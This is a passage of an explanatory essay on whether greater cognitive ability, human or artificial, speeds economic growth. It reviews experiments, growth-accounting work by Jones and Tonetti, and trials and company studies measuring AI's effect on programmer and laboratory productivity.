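Derex and colleagues (2019) asked whether people need to understand a technology in order to improve it. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts and passed their last two designs, with the results, to the next student in a chain of five.

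Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would win. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the wheels improved a great deal without any gain in understanding.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory that covered only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of design.

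The anthropologist Olivier Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, objected that the students had some understanding, even if it was imperfect. They moved the weights selectively, avoiding arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects, which must have saved them many useless attempts.

The experiment supports Model 2's claim that goal-achieving ability can rise while cognitive ability stays the same. But the task suited trial and error, because only two properties of the wheel mattered and each run took about half a minute. People cannot develop a vaccine or a space rocket that way at a reasonable cost. A good enough physicist could also calculate a nearly perfect wheel and skip most of the attempts. For Model 1 to hold, something similar must be true of most technology.

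### Fishing tools in the Pacific

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. They compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans, counting the types of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited bamboo crab trap has 16.

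Larger populations had more tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 types of tool, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Contact with other islands also seemed to matter. Ridley, in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*, compares well-connected Yap, which had 43 tools, with remote Santa Cruz, which had almost as many people but only 24. The effect of population was far from proportional, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many types of tool.

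Henrich proposed a mechanism in 2004 in which learners copy the most skilled person they know but usually do a little worse. In a large population, someone occasionally matches or surpasses the expert, while in a small one the skill gradually declines. He used this to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the model's mechanism and the evidence for it. Children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert, and when the model assumes this kind of learning, it no longer links skill to population size. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to produce. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy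 bark canoes.

Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed the eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population mattered. Neither accounted for larger societies having more specialists, who can spend more time practising difficult skills. Dwight Read had earlier argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that the data from Oceania and Tasmania do not support Henrich's model.

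The link between population size and the complexity of tools appears to be stronger among farmers than among hunter-gatherers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools across 40 societies, and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of food shortages did not explain the variation. But *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* lists findings on both sides and calls the hypothesis highly debated.

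None of these studies measured cognitive ability, so even if population matters, they do not compare the effect of more people with that of cleverer people. They fit Kremer's account, in which more minds produce more ideas. They also suggest that specialisation and trade may matter as much as population size, which is closer to Model 2.

### Test scores, wages and invention

Differences in cognitive ability between individuals are easier to study. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points, and about two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average.

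Hanushek, Schwerdt, Wiederhold and Woessmann (2015), in *Returns to Skills around the World*, compared workers in more than 20 rich and middle-income countries. A numeracy score one standard deviation higher was associated with wages about 18 percent higher on average, and 28 percent higher in the United States. Garett Jones and W. Joel Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, put the typical wage difference at 1 percent per IQ point, or about 16 percent per standard deviation.

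These advantages are useful but small compared with the effect of where someone works. In *The Place Premium* (2008), Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett compared the wages of workers inside and outside the United States who had the same country of birth, education and experience. Those in the United States often earned several times as much. Moving to an economy with better machines, firms and institutions can therefore raise a person's output far more than a large difference in test scores does. This is some of the best evidence for Model 2, although it does not show how much those surroundings depend on the abilities of the people who built them.

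Wages are also a poor measure of what a person adds to growth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. If cognitive ability matters mainly because it leads to inventions, most of its effect will not appear in inventors' pay.

Finland has unusually good data on cognitive ability because its army tests nearly all young men. Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the results to records of income, education and patents. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the scores predicted invention more strongly than they predicted becoming a doctor or lawyer. The link held between brothers of similar age, so family background cannot fully explain it. Part of the effect came through education.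 High scores were also associated with a larger increase in invention among men with richer fathers, which suggests that some able men from poorer families never got the chance to invent.

This is the evidence about individuals that most favours Model 1, since new technology drives growth in the leading economies. But the study shows who becomes an inventor, not how much a country invents. If companies have a fixed number of research jobs and hire the highest scorers, scores will predict patents even if raising everyone's score would produce few extra inventions.

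### Why the gaps between countries look larger

Test scores are associated with much larger economic differences among countries than among individuals. Jones and Schneider (2006) ran 1,330 growth regressions with different control variables, and average national IQ was statistically significant in 99.8 percent of them. One extra IQ point was associated with annual growth in income per person that was 0.11 percentage points higher. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012) used international school tests from 50 countries. Starting income and years of schooling explained about a quarter of the variation in growth between 1960 and 2000, and adding test scores raised this to nearly three quarters.

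The table compares the outcomes associated with a difference of one standard deviation in scores. The last column of figures for countries assumes that the lower-scoring country grows by 2 percent a year.

| Comparison | Direct association | Income advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (Jones and Schneider) | 1 percent higher wages per IQ point | 16 percent |
| Individuals (Hanushek and colleagues) | 18 percent higher wages | 18 percent |
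| Countries (Jones and Schneider) | 1.65 points more growth a year | about 90 percent after 40 years |
| Countries (Hanushek and Woessmann) | about 2 points more growth a year | about 120 percent after 40 years |

In a 2011 article on national IQ in Asia, Jones gave four reasons why a country might gain more from cognitive ability than an individual does. People with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more and support market-friendly policies, all of which also benefit their neighbours. They also make it possible to use technologies in which one mistake ruins the product, as in Kremer's O-ring model.

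If Jones is right, the larger national effect would only partly carry over to AI, because much of it would come from institutions and cooperation, which Model 2 treats as separate limits on growth. More reliable machines would help with fragile production, but running a million intelligent programs at a company does not make the country's voters wiser or its citizens more willing to save.

The national figures may also exaggerate the effect of ability. Rich countries have better food, health care and schools, which raise test scores, so growth may cause high scores as well as the reverse, and good government could raise both. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule this out in several ways, including by studying immigrants in the United States. Those who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more, while immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not.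 This is good evidence that schooling builds useful skills, but it concerns individual wages, so it can't confirm the much larger effect on national growth.

Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) criticised Hanushek and Woessmann for comparing average scores on tests taken between 1964 and 2003 with growth over much the same years. When Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years that followed, the relationship was weaker and inconsistent.

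The IQ data that Jones and Schneider used have worse problems. They come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, which relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the African studies and calculated an average well over ten points higher than Lynn's. They also doubted that the tests measured the same abilities in Africa as in Europe.

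The United States gives another reason for caution. Its average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. By Jones and Schneider's estimate, 15 extra points over 50 years should have added 1.65 percentage points to annual growth, but growth in income per person stayed near 2 percent. Perhaps the higher scores reflected familiarity with tests more than greater ability, or falling research productivity cancelled out the gains. Or high scores may mainly help poorer countries adopt existing technology, as South Korea and Taiwan did after 1960. In that case, the national studies would provide little evidence about an economy that has to invent its own new technology.

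### Beyond the human range

All these estimates compare people with other people. An IQ score is based on a person's rank among others, so a point has no fixed size that researchers could extend to machines. If each point added 1 percent to output without limit, a worker 100 points above average would produce only 2.7 times as much as an average one. This small figure depends on the human pattern continuing, which supporters of Model 1 deny.

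Machines also differ from people in ways that test scores do not measure. Firms could copy a trained system exactly, whereas people learn imperfectly from their teachers. If Henrich is right that population size and copying accuracy limit the accumulation of knowledge, cheap copies would remove both limits. His collective-brain thesis, like Kremer's account, would then support explosive growth from more minds rather than better ones. The gain might be smaller if the copies all thought alike, because they could all make the same mistakes.

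Speed has less predictable effects. Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times faster than the students who worked on Derex's wheel. Each run down the track still takes about 25 seconds, so if the machine learns only by trial and error, it will spend nearly all its time waiting. If it can instead calculate the best design and test it once, it gains a great deal. Comparisons among people cannot show how much technology could be designed this way, because no person has been able to think through so many designs before building one.

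## Growth accounting: what past automation did to output

Vinding challenges supporters of Model 1 to explain why growth has not sped up since about 1950, even though computers have surpassed people at one mental skill after another. Charles Jones, in an article quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near its usual 2 percent a year. He adds that many earlier inventions, such as better instruments, also automated part of research, apparently without changing the long-run growth rate.

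A steady growth rate could mean that computers added little, or that growth would have slowed without them, a possibility Jones raises in his slides. To tell which, economists have to estimate what growth would have been without automation. The most detailed attempt is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and Tonetti. The numbers in version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, differ noticeably from those in the January draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn on the title page that they may change again.

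### Separating better machines from better workers

Jones and Tonetti try to explain the growth of total factor productivity, using American data for private business and agriculture since 1950 and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. They ask how much of that growth came from machines getting better at their tasks and how much from people getting better at theirs. A remainder covers everything else, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources between firms.

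In their model, the pieces fit together as follows:

productivity growth = workers' improvement + other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead

When machines improve at their tasks faster than workers improve at theirs, the difference adds to output growth only in proportion to capital's share of income, because machines do only some of the tasks.

The lead isn't in official statistics, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. In private business, output per worker (adjusted for changes in labour's share of income) rose by 2.3 percent a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks contributed to that rise. With 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks automated each year and σ at 0.3, this contribution is 1.7 / (1 − σ), or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves −0.1 percent a year for workers' improvement and other sources combined.

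Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the machines' lead must have contributed about 1.3 points. Capital earned 35 percent of income, and dividing the contribution by that share gives a lead of 3.6 points a year, using unrounded figures.

The finding that workers barely improved in 70 years leaves out the effect of longer schooling, which the official figures had already removed. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950.

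The calculation depends on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, firms start with tasks that use at least as much labour as the typical task still done by people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. If firms had started with tasks that used little labour, automation would have freed few workers and explained less of the rise in output per worker. Nobody has tested the assumption directly.

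The share of tasks that machines perform is even harder to establish, because no statistical agency records it. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could do, such as fitting a windscreen. They then asked it how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and took a simple average. For private business, the average rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

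Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement". A language model may well give roughly the right date for when robots took over spot-welding in car plants, but it seems less likely to estimate correctly whether machines did 20 or 40 percent of some broader task in 1967. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent bias.

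### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that no more tasks were automated after 1950, but that existing machines kept improving at their actual pace. For the four industries, they use 1987 instead of 1950.

| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead, points per year | Productivity growth lost without further automation |
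|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. In private business, losing 87 percent of productivity growth means that productivity would have risen by about 12 percent between 1950 and 2023, instead of about 140 percent.

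The loss is so large because, if machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, people would have spent a shrinking share of their income on those tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Further improvements in the machines would then have added almost nothing to output.

This directly answers Vinding's challenge. A machine that is already superhuman at arithmetic adds little to growth by becoming a million times better at it. On these estimates, growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks. The rate was fairly steady, at about 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year and slightly less since 2000, so there was no reason for growth to accelerate.

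The 87 percent depends on counting all later improvements in a machine as a result of automation. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes over the following decades as the machine improves and the worker does not. Jones and Tonetti accept that automation's contribution is zero if only the switch is counted. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies, where the answer depends on whether Apple and Google still count as new.

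The result is fairly robust to a lower σ. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57 percent of productivity growth in private business. At σ = 0.5, it would have removed 134 percent of that growth, so productivity would have fallen. That case implies that workers and other sources together were reducing productivity by 0.9 percent a year, which seems implausible over seven decades. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rates are too high.

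The automation rates are the bigger problem, because they are the least reliable measurement in the study and the historical conclusion depends heavily on them. If the true rates were half of ChatGPT's estimates, the minimum lead for machines in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would become negative.

These accounts also don't separate thinking from physical work. A combine harvester and a spreadsheet both count as capital taking over a task. Even if the 87 percent figure is right, it does not show whether a shortage of cognitive ability was holding growth back, because much of the gain may have come from engines and assembly robots. It does suggest that even spectacular progress at a few cognitive tasks is unlikely to change the growth rate much.

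### The falling income of computers

The share of national income that goes to the owners of computers is separate evidence on weak links. In American private business, information technology's share of income rose from around 3.7 percent before the internet boom of the late 1990s to 4.3 percent at the boom's height, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computers are now everywhere. In a competitive market, a 3 percent share means that 10 percent more computing would raise output by about 0.3 percent.

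Jones and Tonetti point out that we should expect this if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.3, halving the price of a fixed set of tasks raises the quantity people buy by about 23 percent, so spending on those tasks falls by 38 percent.

The figures support a σ below 1 much more strongly than they support the specific value of 0.3. If the price of computing had fallen a thousandfold since 2000, with σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.03 percent. The actual share fell by less than a third. Either computers took over a great many new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti believe, or σ is much closer to 1, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which.

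Other estimates of σ come from studies of how firms combine capital and labour. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machinery, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite three sources:

- Gechert and colleagues (2022), who combined the results of many earlier studies and argued for an average of 0.3
- Oberfield and Raval (2021), who estimated values between 0.5 and 0.7
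- Young (2025), who found values of around 0.4 to 0.5

All three estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, whereas σ measures substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms can also hand whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour seem easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ and set it to 0.3.

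That is a reasonable choice, but small differences in σ matter a great deal once machines do almost everything. The estimates also come from economies that changed gradually, so they may not hold for a change as large as AI could bring. σ could rise if firms found ways around tasks that became extremely scarce, or fall if the last human tasks were the hardest to do without.

### Two simulated futures

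To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the same model. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. The improved machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2 in the idea production function.

In one simulation of the model, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

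| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not this century | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, the growth path looks the same whether machines eventually do every task, leave people 3 percent of tasks forever, or leave them a share that shrinks toward zero. Slow growth until 2100 would therefore not show which of these three assumptions is right.

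The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent per person, about twice the long-run American rate. Its dates are therefore best read as years after such rapid improvement begins. If machines outside computing began improving that fast only in 2035, income would become infinite before 2075 rather than before 2060.

Φ (capital phi) measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. When Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even with a constant population. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. An automation rate of 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.7 in the slow simulation would probably raise its Φ above 1.

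Crossing the threshold by a little would hardly matter for anyone alive today. In a simplified version of the model, the time until income becomes infinite is

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

With Φ at 1.1 and growth starting at 2 percent, the explosion is 500 years away. With the values from the fast simulation, it is about 23 years away, though the full model takes nearly 40 years because the weak links slow growth. An economy can therefore meet the mathematical condition for an explosion and still grow at an ordinary pace for centuries.

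The results have changed between drafts. In the abstract of their January version, Jones and Tonetti put the lead of machines over workers and other sources combined at 5 points a year or more. In a February talk, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In Jones's slides from May, the highest growth rate marked in the fast simulation is 13.0 percent, up from 9.6 percent in March, while the rates in the slow simulation rose by only about a tenth of a point. The slow forecast seems fairly stable, but the fast one is sensitive to details of the calibration.

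Despite the results of both simulations, Jones writes in the abstract of his article that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He adds that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) reproduces the abstract.

### Is AI different from earlier machines?

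Coey's main complaint is that the model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist could have written down its basic parts ten years ago. He thinks it is a sensible way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to break with the past.

In the model, one general stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. The single stock also prevents AI from improving itself directly. Better AI can speed up research only by raising total economic output, part of which funds more research. The model by Davidson and colleagues separates different kinds of research and produces an explosion much sooner.

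Coey also questions whether λ and φ would stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Φ is proportional to λ / (1 − φ), so if φ rose from −2 to −1, Φ in the slow simulation would increase by half, from 0.95 to about 1.4. That is enough for an eventual explosion, although the simplified formula still puts it more than a century away. Coey doesn't raise the same doubt about σ, but it could apply there too, given where the estimates come from.

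He also suggests adding digital workers, which companies could produce by investing in AI, to the people and machines in the model. Jones and Tonetti's equations already allow capital to replace labour in any task, so this would change the forecast only if digital workers multiplied faster than other machines or were better at the tasks people still do. His last suggestion, to let people and machines work together on a task, may be more damaging. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better computer never makes a person better at a bottleneck task. An electrician who uses AI to diagnose a fault doesn't fit this assumption. If such cooperation is common, people could get better at their tasks much faster than the half a percent a year that the simulations assume.

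Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and quotes the saying "It takes a model to beat a model". His points show that the slow-growth simulation assumes much of what AI optimists dispute, but they don't show that growth will be fast.

The Bayesian Investor blog focuses less on the form of the equations than on the rate of automation. Its author argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when researchers moved from systems that did one task to systems that can apply what they learn to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for this to have had much effect. As evidence that the trend has changed, the author cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The author extends this pattern to physical work, arguing that robots no longer need fundamentally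 new software, only more data, more computing power and fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If firms kept automating the remaining tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, people would still do about 14 percent in 2040. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, people would do about 9 percent. To leave people only 1 percent of tasks by 2040, firms would have to automate about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

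General-purpose robots could conceivably cause such a break, because one design could take over thousands of tasks at once. Historical averages are a poor guide to the effects of such a machine. But people can go on doing a task long after a machine has been shown to do it. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

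### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that if computers were about to take over production, then productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of the capital stock, for example, should already be rising. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

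Jones and Tonetti's figures partly update Nordhaus's test. Capital's share of income in private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, and a rising share is what would count as evidence in the test. At that pace, the share would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent. The rise might also have nothing to do with automation, since higher profits from weaker competition would also increase capital's measured share. Computers' share of income has been falling, which suggests they are still far from taking over production.

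The test of capital's share could also miss a growth explosion. In the version of the fast simulation where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share of income stays at around 37 percent while income per person heads toward infinity. Observers would see growth speed up, but they could not predict the explosion from the division of income between capital and labour.

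## AI at work: trials, firms and national statistics

Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, when few firms had used modern AI for long. Later studies have examined its use in particular jobs and companies. A trial can isolate the effect of AI but covers only a few people doing a few kinds of work. Company records cover much more work, but other things change at a company while its staff take up AI. National statistics cover the whole economy, which makes it very hard to isolate AI's contribution.

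### Experienced programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so other differences between the groups should roughly even out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR with 16 programmers. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, from a large software project they already worked on. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job.

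Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of almost 40 percent.

Because the programmers fixed their list of tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting one task into three or writing longer code. The result is still imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured is probably the more lasting finding, since many claims about AI at work rely on people's own estimates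 of the time they save.

The tools soon improved, and METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

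METR regards both estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

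Even a few missing jobs of that kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52 percent. If the programmer withholds the long job, the trial records a saving of only 10 percent. The true benefit is smaller if nobody would have done the long job without AI. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one job had taken.

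METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up programmers materially. That is a reasonable reading of the interviews and the missing jobs, but METR has no good estimate of how large the speedup is.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Programming happens entirely on a computer, where AI faces the fewest physical obstacles. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do hands-on work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves standard biology procedures. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025.

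The main outcome was completing the three central procedures. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). AI also made no statistically significant difference to any of the five individual procedures across all participants, although the group with AI did somewhat better on four of them. For example, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without.

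So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate, the group with AI would have had only about five more successes. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the procedures in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that the success rate at a typical procedure was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

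The participants' experience suggests two reasons why the gain was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often got the specifics wrong when a task needed precise analysis. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Better models could correct the errors, but people would still need practice to become good with their hands.

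The trial supports Model 2's claim that knowing more is not the same as being able to do more. But it tested beginners using mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence of what an expert could do with a better model. Reasoning ability also seemed to matter in the lab. Among people without AI, those who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

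### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers each submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the paper compares the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use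 stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first took up AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated.

The study did not randomly assign who used AI or how much, and productive developers may simply use it more, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, but neither was clearly different from zero. The company also paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

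There is little sign that people inflated the number of pull requests, although the public target gave them a reason to. The typical pull request got larger, and the extra ones were mostly new features and bug fixes. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. These findings don't show what the extra code was worth to customers.

The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from the people who checked the code. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. People did more reviewing than before, but the company closed the gap mostly by handing review to AI:

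| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Suppose people wrote comments on 39 of 100 pull requests before the change and on 65 of 310, or 21 percent, afterwards. Careful human review therefore rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. If the company had still required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, the same effort would have been enough for only 167 pull requests, and total output could have risen by 67 percent instead of 210 percent.

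So the company avoided the bottleneck by giving much of the slow task to machines and having people check a smaller share of the code, as critics of weak-link models would predict. It is less clear whether it could do this without harming the quality of the code. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, but that measure would miss code that is hard to maintain and faults that take years to appear. Review seems to be limited elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by people and AI together are closed without any explicit review.

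The effect also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may help explain why Becker and colleagues found a slowdown, since the programmers they studied worked on large, mature projects.

### From writing code to software that people use

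Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by 2025 many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

The study covered three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. The table gives the percentage increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool, with measures of output ordered from the smallest unit of work to the largest. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version that others can install.

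| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 |

The main result is that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The last column combines results from different developers in different years, so nobody has observed one group gaining 30 percent. It also excludes any effect of autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves but may write code that helps people publish more.

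Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found 23 percent more commits in the long run. Docker may make people more productive, so 23 percent is an upper limit on the error from this timing. That is small compared with the 109 percent increase for supervised agents, but not compared with the 36 percent for autocomplete.

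Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They use the same kind of equation as the weak-link models. If one stage's output rises by a factor G, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, that stage's output rises by the factor

(θ × G^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where θ (theta) is the weight of the previous stage's output. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which turn the expression into (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

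Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so G starts at 3.28. Applying the formula once predicts 54 percent more files, compared with a measured 51 percent. Applying it repeatedly, each time to the previous result, predicts 30 percent more commits (36 measured), 19 percent more pull requests (11 measured), 13 percent more projects (14 measured) and 9 percent more releases (10 measured). The fit is good, although a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a fair range of data.

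Even if autocomplete had instead produced infinitely many lines of code, the formula would give only 59 percent more files and 9.5 percent more releases. On this account, tripling the speed of writing code had already brought nearly all the benefit possible from faster writing alone, because people still had to organise, check and publish the code.

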